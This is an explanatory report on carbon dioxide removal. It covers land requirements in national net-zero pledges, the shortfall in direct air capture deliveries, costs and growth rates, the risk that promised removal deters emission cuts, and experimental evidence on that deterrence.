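The review also assessed whether governments were likely to keep their pledges, by checking for a net-zero target in law, policies already in force, and a published plan with projections for land. Only the European Union, Britain and South Korea met all the criteria. The criteria test seriousness more than ambition, since South Korea meets them while planning for a smaller land sink. A legal target doesn't guarantee the removal, either. The European Union has the only binding removal target in the G20, which is for its land to remove a net 310 million tonnes a year in 2030. *Policymaking and governance* (Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues,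 2026) cites the European Environment Agency's conclusion that the bloc is highly unlikely to meet it. Europe's forests are absorbing less because of drought, pests, fire and heavier logging.

### Too few tonnes and too much land

Critics of these pledges say that countries promise too little removal, and also that they promise more than the land can provide. Both can be true because governments rely mostly on forests, and only about a third mention novel methods in their long-term strategies. A pledge can therefore fall short of the tonnes of removal in the scenarios and still need an implausible area of trees.

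The main estimate of how much land the pledges would use comes from Dooley, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Over-reliance on land for carbon dioxide removal in net-zero climate pledges* (2024). They read the pledges and long-term strategies that countries had submitted by the end of 2023, and were able to estimate the land area for 140 of 194 countries. Where a government stated an area, they used that figure. Where it promised tonnes of removal, they divided the tonnes by the amount a hectare of that kind of forest absorbs in that climate. Where it promised a number of trees or a share of forest cover, they calculated the area from data on tree density or national land area.

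The total is 990 million hectares between 2020 and 2060, with a range of 892 to 1,087 million. That is slightly more than the area of the United States and about two-thirds of the world's cropland. About 555 million hectares would involve restoring damaged forests, farmland and pasture without changing their use. The other 435 million would become new forest or energy crops, which can displace farming, grazing and wildlife. If governments spread that conversion evenly to 2050, it would cover up to 13 million hectares a year, compared with the roughly 7 million a year that investors acquired during the rush for farmland in poorer countries between 2007 and 2014.

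Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Canada account for over 70 percent of this area. Russia promised to more than double what its managed land absorbs, which the team converted to 350 million hectares. Saudi Arabia promised to plant about 40 billion trees in neighbouring countries, which comes to 200 million hectares at 200 trees per hectare, but only 40 million at 1,000 trees per hectare. Without Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which has now left the Paris Agreement, about 330 million hectares remain.

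Dooley and colleagues concede that they may have overestimated the area governments intend to use, since the largest figures come from promises made in tonnes rather than area. They also think the total is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out 51 countries that gave no usable figures, some of them heavily forested. But if a government never intended to use the land, it has no way to remove the tonnes it promised. Dominica and Equatorial Guinea have pledged removal that would take more land than their entire territory, which suggests that nobody checked whether they had enough.

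The estimates in tonnes and in hectares cover different sets of promises. Lebling and colleagues found no stated role for removal in Russia's or Saudi Arabia's pledges for 2030 and 2035, so the two countries add nothing to the promised increase for those years, but they account for more than half of the land total.

The UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *The 2025 Land Gap Report* (2025) summarises a newer count, covering pledges that countries filed up to November 2025. The total is again over a billion hectares, an area larger than China. The two counts are not independent, because Dooley and colleagues built on an earlier Land Gap report. The new edition also finds that current commitments would still allow 4 million hectares of deforestation and 16 million of forest degradation in 2030.

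Lamb and colleagues want governments to pledge more removal as well as deeper emissions cuts, while Dooley and colleagues reject expanding removal to close the gap. They ask instead for faster cuts and for restoration to come before tree planting. Pledging more forest would narrow the gap in tonnes but put more pressure on land. Pledging novel removal would ease that pressure, at least if it did not come from energy crops, but would depend on an industry that has so far delivered very little.

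### What buyers ordered and what arrived

Buyers in the voluntary carbon market, where companies pay for removal that no law requires, signed contracts for about 40 million tonnes in 2025, according to Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*. That is about 20 times what novel methods removed that year, but the comparison is loose because a contract can cover many years of deliveries and the market also sells credits from forests. Microsoft bought 82 percent of the credits from novel methods.

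The gap between capacity and delivery is clearest in direct air capture. The verified total for 2025 was about 1,500 tonnes, all from Orca and Mammoth, two plants in Iceland run by the Swiss company Climeworks. That is less than half of the 4,000 tonnes a year that Orca alone was built to capture. Registries may add a little for November and December, and a few other new plants had no verified removals yet.

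The previous edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, in 2024, credited Orca with removing its full capacity of 4,000 tonnes in 2023. Registry data later showed that the plant had captured much less. Smith and colleagues now say that direct air capture has grown 18-fold since 2023, which puts that year's removal below 100 tonnes, about 2 percent of capacity. Both plants captured more in 2025 than in 2024.

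These are gross figures, which don't subtract the emissions from making and running the equipment. Published analyses of Orca and Mammoth put net removal anywhere between 23 and 90 percent of gross. Estimates vary even more for ethanol plants with carbon capture, which supply all of today's BECCS. Nearly every captured tonne is a net removal if analysts count only the capture equipment, but a plant may emit 1.68 tonnes for each tonne it captures if they also count the farming and the land that the crops take up.

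Plans for new plants have been just as unreliable. In 2023 the first edition of the assessment added up company announcements and projected that novel removal would grow from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to over 11 million in 2025, but it reached only 2 million. The main reason was the delay of a pipeline that would have carried carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest to storage in North Dakota. Its developer suspended construction until 2028 after local opposition.

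Plants now operating or under construction would bring novel removal capacity to 8.4 million tonnes in 2030. But in recent years developers have achieved only about 20 percent of the capacity they projected. If they add the same share of what they now plan, capacity in 2030 will be a little over 3 million tonnes, compared with about 70 million needed in the scenarios with prompt emissions cuts.

### What a tonne costs

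The cheap methods need land. Carbon Brief puts the cost of forestry at $5 to $53 a tonne. Storing carbon in farm soils costs up to $150 a tonne, and can pay for itself if crop yields rise. But a fire or a change of ownership can return carbon stored in these ways to the air within years. Direct air capture stores carbon for far longer and needs little land, but it is among the most expensive methods.

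At $200 a tonne, which is below the upper estimate for most methods, closing the 5.2-billion-tonne gap in 2050 would cost about $1 trillion a year. Public funding for demonstration projects is far smaller. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) counts $5.4 billion announced worldwide since 2019, or $7.9 billion if the United States pays out everything it set aside for direct air capture, though that payout is now doubtful.

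### Could fast growth make up the difference?

The hopeful case is that removal can keep growing fast enough. Companies' announced ambitions add up to 5.29 billion tonnes of novel removal a year by 2050. Nemet and colleagues calculate that reaching this from 2 million tonnes would take growth of 37 percent a year. Global solar capacity grew by 36 percent a year from 1975 to 2018, and the number of electric vehicles grew by 80 percent a year from 2005 to 2019. Novel removal has been growing at about 40 percent a year, according to Edwards and colleagues. On this view, novel removal looks negligible in 2025 because the industry is young, as solar power was in the 1980s.

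Edwards and colleagues nevertheless call 40 percent insufficient. A calculation starting from 2.04 million tonnes a year in 2025 shows why.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 40% a year | 11 | 59 | 9,200 |
| Growth of 21% a year | 5 | 13 | 230 |
| Novel removal in scenarios with prompt cuts | 70 | 360 | 3,500 |

Growth of 40 percent would comfortably exceed the 2050 requirement but miss the 2030 and 2035 requirements by a factor of six. The tonnes not removed in those years would stay in the air until somebody removed them later. The argument therefore supports the view that the 2050 scale is reachable if growth continues at this pace for 25 years.

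The 21 percent row is the industry's actual pace from 2023 to 2025, when novel removal rose from 1.4 to 2.04 million tonnes. It may be unfairly low, because the largest BECCS plant, in Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide for eleven months after its operators found fluid moving in the storage rock. Without that pause, growth would have been about 29 percent. At that rate, novel removal would reach about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2050, a third of what the scenarios need. Small differences in the rate greatly change the total over 25 years, and five years of data are not enough to tell which rate will last.

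The average also doesn't show which methods are growing. Biochar has driven the recent increase, whereas direct air capture makes up 71 percent of what companies have announced for 2050. To go from 1,500 tonnes to that share, direct air capture would have to grow about 80 percent a year for 25 years. Electric vehicles sustained that pace for 14 years. Rapid early growth is easier from such a small base, especially when existing plants have spare capacity, but the comparison with solar power's 36 percent does not apply to direct air capture.

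Nemet and colleagues also compared the goals for 2030 with the growth of 181 earlier technologies and found a few, such as lithium-ion batteries and internet traffic, that grew faster than even the most ambitious goal requires. Because these are technologies that spread, they show that such growth is possible but give little evidence of how often a young industry achieves it. Solar panels and electric cars had buyers who wanted electricity and transport, whereas removal depends on governments to create a market, as Lebling and colleagues point out. Britain plans to legislate in 2028 so that its emissions trading scheme can include removal from BECCS and direct air capture from 2029.

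## How could the promise of later removal delay emission cuts?

People may cut emissions more slowly because they expect carbon removal later. This worry is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. If the expectation did not slow cuts, the shortfall in removal would do little harm.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because one expects protection from the consequences. Lin (2013), writing about technologies that intervene in the climate, gave the example of flood insurance, which can lead people to build on flood plains. The homeowner chooses the site and the insurer pays for the repairs, so the insurer raises the premium or makes the owner pay the first part of any loss. In 2016, Anderson and Peters called negative emissions "a moral hazard par excellence".

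Critics found the insurance term "moral hazard" a poor fit. An airline that keeps burning kerosene in the hope of later removal has no insurance policy and pays no premium, and nobody has set money aside for a claim. A homeowner who grows careless after buying flood insurance is still the one whose house would flood, whereas the people who relax about emissions are often not the people who will suffer from them. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, made a similar complaint about the debate on reflecting sunlight. They preferred the economic term "crowding out", because the word "moral" makes any trade-off look like a failing. Lenzi (2018), in *The ethics of negative emissions*, adds that a moral hazard is a moral problem only if the behaviour it encourages is bad. Health insurance may lead people to see a doctor sooner, for instance, and few would object to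 that.

Risk compensation is a closer parallel. A driver who fits better brakes may go a little faster and end up with about the same risk as before. A briefing by Lancaster University (2020) compares the effect of carbon removal to eating an extra doughnut after a healthy run. In both examples, the improvement has already happened, and the person who responds to it bears the result. With promised carbon removal, the extra emissions come first, and the removal is left to other people, who may not manage it.

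Most researchers on carbon removal now use the term mitigation deterrence for the reduction or delay of emission cuts caused by the prospect or pursuit of removal. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies*, defined it broadly enough to cover any alternative to cutting emissions. Their definition does not require anyone to feel insured by the prospect of removal or to intend delay. If a carbon market accepts cheap removal credits, the price of emitting falls, and a factory owner who has never heard of removal will cut emissions less.

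The promise of removal does harm when it deters emission cuts and removal then proves a worse substitute than people expected. If a tonne removed were as good as a tonne never emitted, swapping one for the other would lose nothing. But removal may fail, stored carbon may escape, and burying carbon dioxide does not clean the air people breathe, as cutting fossil fuels does. Markusson and his co-authors suspect that better information for ministers would not close the gap between what people expect of removal and what it delivers, because owners of oil fields and power stations benefit from the promise even if nobody builds the technology. That part of their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure the effect.

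### Three routes from a promise to extra emissions

McLaren (2016) acknowledged in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management* that deterrence is hard to detect in practice. In 2020, McLaren instead estimated how much carbon would be at risk if deterrence had its full effect, treating three routes separately. The estimates are in tonnes of carbon, each equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

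On the first route, planned removal replaces emission cuts and then fails. Suppose a government lets its livestock industry count carbon stored in farm soils against the emissions from cattle, and so drops a plan to encourage people to eat less beef. If farmers later plough the land and the carbon escapes, the air holds more greenhouse gas than it would have if the government had never considered soil storage. If the government had kept the beef plan and added soil storage to it, the failure would have undone only the additional benefit from storage.

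Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot include removing between 71 and 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. McLaren assumed that 70 percent of this removal would replace emission cuts and then never happen, which gives 50 to 197 billion tonnes of extra emissions. Newer modelling that included direct air capture raised the top of that range to 229 billion. The 70 percent comes from comparing model runs that use a lot of removal with runs that use little or none. Other comparisons gave shares from 35 to 84 percent.

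The second route is that removal itself causes new emissions. Oil companies inject carbon dioxide into ageing fields to push out more oil, and a BECCS plant can earn money by selling them the carbon dioxide it captures. For each extra barrel, about 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide stays underground, but producing and burning the barrel releases about 430 to 570 kilograms. Energy crops can also cause emissions if they displace farmers who then clear forest elsewhere. McLaren estimated the two effects together at 25 to 134 billion tonnes of carbon. The oil figure assumes that the extra barrels add to what the world would burn anyway, so it would be lower if some of them replaced other oil.

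On the third route, people drop cuts simply because they expect removal, with no plan that matches the two. McLaren gives the example of volunteers who plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes. The volunteers may feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes in return, and so may the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees. If all four do so, they emit 400 tonnes while the trees remove 100, even though each has acted reasonably from their own point of view.

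To estimate how many emission cuts could be lost this way, McLaren started with those that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a price that advocates often say removal will beat. These cuts total about 543 billion tonnes of carbon over the century. McLaren then subtracted the emissions that the carbon budget still allows and the removal already planned, which left 182 to 297 billion tonnes, and assumed that all of these remaining cuts would be lost.

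The warming column below applies the IPCC's central ratio of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Route | Billion tonnes of carbon | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal replaces cuts, then fails | 50–229 | 180–840 | 0.1–0.4 °C |
| Removal causes new emissions | 25–134 | 90–490 | 0.04–0.2 °C |
| People drop cuts in expectation of removal | 182–297 | 670–1,090 | 0.3–0.5 °C |
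| All three | 371–545 | 1,360–2,000 | 0.6–0.9 °C |

The rows cannot simply be added together, because the more removal a plan contains, the fewer expensive cuts remain to be dropped. The low end of the first route therefore goes with the high end of the third. McLaren's most quoted figure, up to 1.4 °C of extra warming, assumes both the largest total and a climate that is much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimate.

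The third route is the least certain, because nobody knows what share of the expensive cuts people would abandon, yet it supplies four-fifths of the lower total and a third of the upper one. If people abandoned half of those cuts, the combined warming would be roughly 0.4 to 0.75 °C. The first two routes are also hard to combine, since plants that nobody builds cannot supply gas to oil fields. Both could occur if operators built the plants and the plants later failed, a case McLaren allows for. Without the second route, the range is about 0.6 to 0.7 °C.

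McLaren called the total a plausible worst case, and left out ways removal might help emission cuts, such as by making capture equipment cheaper for factories. But far more carbon would be at risk in a world with higher emissions to begin with, including more than 700 billion tonnes from the third route alone.

### What happens in a model when removal fails

Other researchers have studied what happens if removal fails by running a model on the assumption that removal will arrive, then taking it away. These experiments measure only the delay in emission cuts in the model's solution, which Lenzi calls obstruction by design, not delay by ministers.

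*An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture* (Realmonte et al., 2019) used two models to find the cheapest ways to meet a climate target with DACCS, BECCS and new forests available. It then followed those pathways to 2050, assumed no removal of any kind after that, and let emissions fall by 2 to 5 percent a year, rates that some countries have sustained in the past. In these scenarios, the world emitted 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than planned and overshot the target by 0.15 to 0.8 °C.

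The article's summary gives only the upper figure, 0.8 °C, and attributes it to the absence of DACCS, although the experiment also excluded BECCS and new forests. That figure requires both the slowest cuts and the most sensitive climate. At the central ratio, the same emissions would cause about 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming. These figures also leave out cuts that people drop without a plan, which is McLaren's third route. They are not an independent check on McLaren's first route, because the top of its range comes from the same modelling.

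Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, examined how much to cut emissions now if removal might fail, which is a more useful question for a government. They used one of the same two models and set a probability that large-scale removal would be available after 2030. The model had to set cuts for the 2020s without information about the outcome. With a 20 percent chance of failure, the cheapest plan cut between 3 and 17 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2030 than a plan that assumed removal would be available.

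The upper figure is for a limit of 1.75 °C. With a one-in-five chance that removal would fail, the model's solution had emissions of about 12 billion tonnes in 2030, almost exactly the same as when removal was certain to fail. This happens because the model has to stay within the limit whatever the outcome, which is impossible if cuts are slow and removal then fails. A planner who could accept missing the limit, and who weighed the harm of missing it against the cost of cutting, would respond less sharply to the risk. The result is a good guide for a government that treats its target as a strict limit.

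Grant and colleagues also ran the model with planners who cannot see ahead. The table shows what followed under the 1.75 °C limit.

| What planners assume in the 2020s | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal will come | It stays ten years away for the whole century | Over 400 billion tonnes above budget, and about 0.3 °C above the limit |
| Removal will come | It fails, and planners change course in the 2030s | The model finds no way to meet the limit |
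| Removal will not come | It arrives, and planners slow their cuts | Limit met, with fossil fuel use level for 40 years before it declines |
| Removal will not come | It arrives, and planners keep cutting | About 1.2 °C in 2100 |

In the first row the damage is smaller than in Realmonte and colleagues' worst case, partly because the planners notice the failure every ten years and revise their plan, though they still expect removal to work in the next decade. The last two rows use the same technology and start with the same emission cuts, but their results differ by about half a degree. Continuing to cut emissions, as in the last row, cost only about 20 percent more over the century than a plan with no removal.

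Planning without removal from the start is the expensive option. Emissions would have had to fall by more than two-thirds during the 2020s, and the cost would have peaked at 5 to 6 percent of world output in the mid-2030s. Governments did not make those cuts, so they have already passed up the safer choice in Grant and colleagues' table.

### Who carries the risk

In his 2017 article *Climate dreaming*, the Oxford philosopher Henry Shue argues that relying on later removal would be wrong even if it worked. Shue imagines a person who is offered £750 to hold a revolver to a sleeping stranger's head, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pull the trigger once. Most likely nothing happens and the person collects the money. The gamble is outrageous for four reasons. The sleeper bears the risk but cannot win anything, and the prize is small compared with the possible loss. The sleeper has not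 agreed to take part, and nobody could make up the loss afterwards.

Shue thinks relying on removal has the same four features. Well-off people today save some money, while poorer people, who have no say in the decision, later face either a hotter climate or, if BECCS takes over enough farmland to prevent that, more expensive food. Shue thinks a lucky outcome would not excuse present emitters, just as it would not excuse the person with the revolver.

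Shue also denies that removal can buy time, because some effects of an overshoot will not reverse when the temperature comes down. The Totten Glacier in East Antarctica holds back enough ice to raise the sea by at least 3.5 metres, and researchers have measured warm ocean water flowing beneath the floating ice in front of it. Nobody knows how much more warming would make its retreat unstoppable. If the retreat becomes unstoppable during an overshoot, removing carbon dioxide decades later will not bring the ice back. Shue (2018) concludes that fossil fuel companies that want to keep selling should capture carbon now.

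Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, calls this behaviour passing the buck. Each generation gains from using fossil fuels and can leave much of the cost to the next, and people find reasons to believe this is acceptable. The hope of removal is a convenient reason, since it lets someone postpone a cut and still claim to be on the way to the target. Grant and colleagues' first row, in which every decade leaves the job to the next, follows this pattern.

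The revolver comparison is weakest on the size of the prize, because five or six percent of world output is far more than £750. Grant and colleagues also warn that very fast cuts could fall hardest on poorer households and regions. Shue aims his argument at people who can easily afford to do more, and it holds up well against them. Lenzi suggests a possible "wise overshooting" in which poor countries emit more for a while to end extreme poverty. The people who gain from that would be among those Shue wants to protect, although their children would still bear the risk.

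### Would targets be weaker without removal?

Lenzi's other objection to Shue is that stricter targets need more removal. If removal makes it possible to aim for 1.5 °C, it may spare future people more harm than it risks causing them. *On the Permissibility (Or Otherwise) of Negative Emissions* (2021) presents this as a dilemma, because aiming for 1.5 °C rather than 2 °C means less climate damage but more risk from removal.

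The modelling gives this view some support. Both models used by Realmonte and colleagues failed to reach 1.5 °C when new forest was the only removal available. Adding DACCS made the carbon price needed to meet the targets 60 to more than 90 percent lower, and a government is more likely to adopt a target that its voters can afford. Carbon Gap, which campaigns for carbon removal, adds that starting to build now lowers the risk of failure later.

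In the same runs, however, emissions in 2030 were about the same on the way to 1.5 °C with DACCS as on the way to 2 °C without it. For the first decade, a government with the stricter target would therefore do no more than one with the looser target, and would differ only in promising removal later. If the government would otherwise have aimed for 2 °C, little is lost by 2030 and the promise may bring a gain later. If it would otherwise have made deeper cuts, it has replaced them with a promise of removal.

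Most people in the field answer that the world needs both cuts and removal. In *Beyond 'doing both'*, an article accepted in December 2025, Markusson and several co-authors do not dispute this, but they object that the slogan leaves out the proportions. Carbonfuture, a company that runs a marketplace for removal credits, compares the atmosphere to a bath and says that people must turn off the tap and unplug the drain. A reader could take that to mean half of each, whereas cuts account for most of the reduction in net emissions in the scenarios. The Swiss environment office is clearer, calling avoiding emissions the central element of policy, but it does not say how much emissions must fall or from which sources. Markusson and the others prefer statements like the Club of Rome's in 2023 that coal use without carbon capture must end by 2050 and that the use of oil, and of gas without carbon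 capture, must fall by 60 to 90 percent.

They want governments to specify, sector by sector, which residual emissions they will accept, and to reserve these for essential activities, not those whose emissions are merely expensive or politically awkward to cut. They also write that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5 °C. That wording is too strong, because the figures come from McLaren's worst case and Grant and colleagues' failure scenario, which are calculations of what would follow if deterrence happened.

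Their reply answers the slogan better than the political argument behind it. It shows that a promise to both cut emissions and remove carbon can hide almost any mixture of the two, but not that governments would have accepted a 1.5 °C limit without the prospect of removal. The co-authors also acknowledge that careful wording has limits. They regard some exaggeration as "virtually unavoidable" because a new industry has to advertise its possibilities to attract money, and they worry that the world could end up with too little removal as well as too much. They therefore want governments to set separate targets for cuts and removal, so that a shortfall in either would be visible whatever the promoters say.

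## Is there evidence that the promise of removal delays cuts?

In most experiments, people who read about carbon removal support emission cuts about as much as people who don't. Case studies give more reason for concern, because some industries and governments already count on removal in place of particular cuts. Neither kind of research shows how many tonnes of cuts the promise has prevented, since that depends on what those industries and governments would have done without it.

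### The comparison nobody can make

To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare what a country emits while it expects removal with what it would have emitted without the promise, which they can't observe.

A government might plan to cancel two million tonnes of farm emissions with biochar that never arrives. The promise prevented two million tonnes of cuts if the government would otherwise have made farmers keep fewer cattle, but it prevented none if the government would otherwise have adopted a target two million tonnes weaker. The country's emissions and published plan look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the promise delayed cuts.

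Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the promise of removal delays cuts, because governments that plan for a lot of removal may also have more forest, a stronger farm lobby or a stricter target than others, and any of these could explain a difference in their cuts. Comparing one country's cuts before and after it planned for removal is no easier, because removal entered national plans in the same years that solar panels became cheap and the Paris Agreement raised ambitions.

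Researchers can get around this with an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about removal. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their support for cuts must come from the reading. But researchers can only assign people a text to read or a game to play; they cannot assign a country its climate policy.

### What people do after reading about removal

Reading about carbon removal could reassure people, so that they see less need for cuts, or alarm them, because the situation must be serious if scientists want to take carbon out of the air. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, tested both ideas on 984 American adults. Reading about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for policies to cut emissions.

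EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reported this as a "yes" to the question of whether knowing about removal could put emission cuts at risk. The finding is weaker than that because the effect was indirect. The researchers estimated it by combining the effect of reading about removal on perceived threat with the link between perceived threat and policy support. Reading might also raise support in another way, such as by giving people hope, so overall support could stay level despite the indirect fall.

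The same four researchers published two more experiments in 2022. One was part of a national survey. In the other, they varied whether people read about removal, the harms of climate change, both or neither. The effects were very small or absent, depending on the design, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022). Sol Hart, one of the four, said that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" about weakening support for climate policy. This result deserves more weight than the first because the team was looking for an effect it had already reported.

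In a master's thesis, *Geoengineering and Licensing*, Austin (2020) ran seven experiments with 1,985 people in total. Participants read neutral descriptions of geoengineering, which includes both carbon removal and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight). Austin found no compelling evidence that reading them made people feel less urgency about cutting emissions or less motivation to act for the environment. *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) also found no significant effect of reading about solar geoengineering, but Converse supervised the thesis, so the two studies are not independent.

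The way a technology is described can affect whether it weakens support for cuts. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans different descriptions of solar geoengineering. A very optimistic description, which suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change, lowered support for cuts among conservatives and others alike, while a more moderate one did not. Governments sometimes use wording closer to the optimistic description, as Australia did in its 2021 plan.

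The newest test of balanced information, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), also concerns solar geoengineering. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 2,509 Americans. Some read about solar geoengineering, some about cutting emissions, some about both and some about neither. About 70 percent of those who read about solar geoengineering later recognised it as something experts consider promising, compared with 20 percent of the others, so the information had registered. Average support for eight emission-cutting policies did not change significantly.

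People who read both texts scored 0.053 standard deviations higher than people who read neither (p = 0.099), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.01 to +0.12. A balanced text that also calls for cuts is therefore unlikely to cause more than a tiny immediate fall in support.

Because people can state an opinion without acting on it, Merk and Wagner measured small actions in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They paid for Facebook advertisements by a large American environmental group and counted how many users signed up for its newsletter or "liked" its page. Two of their three experiments included removal and reached about 173,000 users who had shown an interest in the environment. Each user saw only one message. Some saw a plain request for help in cutting emissions. Others saw the same request with a description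 of removal and a warning not to let it distract them. A third group saw a claim that removal could limit climate change without any cuts, and a request for help in exploring removal.

| Share of users who responded | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter: cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Newsletter: cuts, with a warning about removal | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
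| Newsletter: removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Like: cuts only | 2.70% | 2.55% | 3.32% |
| Like: cuts, with a warning about removal | 2.60% | 2.76% | 2.69% |
| Like: removal instead of cuts | 2.13% | 2.22% | 2.43% |

Merk and Wagner conclude from all three experiments that balanced information has little effect in either direction. The newsletter figures fit that conclusion poorly. Sign-ups were 36 percent lower among liberals and 57 percent lower among moderates when the message mentioned removal, even to warn against it. This does not show that removal reassured anyone, because the message with the warning was about twice as long as the plain one and people may have scrolled past it. If users had been looking for an excuse to avoid cuts, the third message should have attracted more of them than the plain one, but it attracted fewer. Merk and Wagner also caution that a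 click on Facebook may be a poor guide to wider beliefs. Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, which Wagner co-directed, helped pay for the study.

Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 American adults about carbon removal. They generally saw removal as an addition to other climate measures and expected removal laws to reduce fossil fuel use and increase renewable energy. These views are reassuring, but they may also delay cuts, because a voter who thinks a removal law will shrink the oil industry has less reason to demand a law that does so directly. The survey did not test that possibility.

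Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, followed people through a six-week online course and found that they became both more accepting of removal and more critical of it. Of the 366 people who answered the first survey and the 83 who answered the last, the researchers could match the answers of only 29 across both. The course had also attracted people already interested in climate solutions.

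### Games in which a later fix might work

Economic games put real money at stake and let players' choices affect one another. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, describe one they first published in 2022. Four "citizens" each received 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and stood to lose them all in a simulated disaster unless the group paid 160 tokens, or 40 each, to prevent it. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could use a free technical fix with a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of averting the disaster. If the fix failed, it did no harm. Citizens learned whether the policymaker had used the fix but not how likely it was to work.

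Citizens paid about the same whether or not the policymaker used the fix. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the possible odds from half of the citizens, which could have made them too hopeful. Citizens still paid around 50 tokens each in every condition, and only slightly more when nobody mentioned a fix.

The design helps explain this result. A citizen who paid 40 tokens kept 60 for certain, while one who paid nothing and trusted the fix could expect about 50, because the fix had an average 50 percent chance of success. Andrews and colleagues chose the numbers so that paying was the better bet. In the climate models, waiting for removal usually looks far cheaper than cutting now, so the game did not test how people behave when delay is tempting.

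The fix also represents geoengineering in general, and it is an odd stand-in for carbon removal. Baiman (2022) objected on a carbon removal mailing list that a free fix that either solves everything or does nothing is closer to solar geoengineering. In the same exchange, Wil Burns, a visiting professor at Northwestern University, called such studies an "extremely sanitized simulation of the real world" and wondered whether politicians would describe the technology as neutrally as experimenters do.

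Two other games used solar geoengineering explicitly. The first, reported in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), had 120 students decide how much of 100 tokens to invest in preventing losses for their group of three. They invested an average of 32.6 tokens when solar geoengineering was unavailable and 41.0 when they could use it afterwards, a significant increase (p = 0.029). Too much cooling also cost players money, and the player who wanted the most cooling set the level for everyone, so the others had a reason to make geoengineering unnecessary.

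The second game added the risk of disaster. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) put 104 people into groups of four and gave each group a total of 200 tokens. A group that contributed 100 tokens was safe. If a group fell short, any single member could use the fix for everyone. All players kept their remaining tokens if the fix worked and lost them if it failed.

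| Chance that the fix works | Average paid in by group | Groups that reached 100 | Players who used the fix, if their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix available | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

Groups paid in more when the fix was dangerous, probably because they feared somebody would use it. That fear does not apply well to carbon removal, which is slow, expensive and impossible for one country to impose on the world. If removal fails, the result is the warming people had hoped to avoid, without any additional disaster.

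A fix with a 90 percent chance of working is the closest match to climate plans, because the models treat removal as nearly certain. With that fix, the average payment fell by 16 percent, but only 48 people played the version with a fix, and the fall was not statistically significant. It was also much smaller than self-interest would suggest. If all four players paid nothing and used the fix, each could expect to keep 45 tokens, compared with 25 if they paid for full protection. Players still paid about 16 tokens each on average.

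In all these games, players who rely on the fix suffer if it fails, unlike most people who now rely on removal.

### Companies that buy or promise removal

It is hard to tell whether offsets or removal credits delay cuts by comparing the emissions of companies that buy them with the emissions of those that don't, because companies choose whether to buy. Buyers may have more money, more climate-minded customers or emissions that are harder to cut. Microsoft, for example, may buy removal credits because it takes its climate target seriously or because buying is easier than using less electricity. Even if buyers cut their emissions faster than other companies, they might have cut faster still without the credits.

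A better comparison would follow companies that entered or left the market because of an outside event, such as a regulator's decision to stop counting credits towards a target. Because the companies would not have chosen the change, any shift in their emissions would be stronger evidence of the credits' effect.

Case studies trace how an industry uses the idea of removal. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces a set of them, all from Europe. In one, Palm and colleagues examined petrochemical companies, which make plastics from oil and gas. The companies present direct air capture as a future source of carbon for plastics and describe the result as a circular economy. This means they don't have to plan to use less oil or make less plastic. It also blurs the meaning of removal, since carbon taken from the air to make a plastic bottle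 returns to the air if somebody burns the bottle.

In another study, on forestry, Stanley found that measuring the carbon in trees more accurately let landowners sell more credits, although the trees stored no more carbon than before. If buyers use those extra credits to justify emissions, the total carbon in the air rises. These studies show that companies benefit from the promise of removal and use it to defend what they already do, but not that plastics makers would have cut production if nobody had invented direct air capture.

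### Governments that count on removal

The clearest evidence about governments comes from rules that let removal replace emissions cuts. In the same set of studies, Brad and Schneider found that the European Union's targets do not fully separate the two. One EU regulation lets member states use carbon absorbed by land and forests to cover emissions from transport and other sectors. A government that uses this option can meet its target with fewer cuts. Companies in farming and biomass, which stand to earn money from storing carbon on land, did most of the lobbying.

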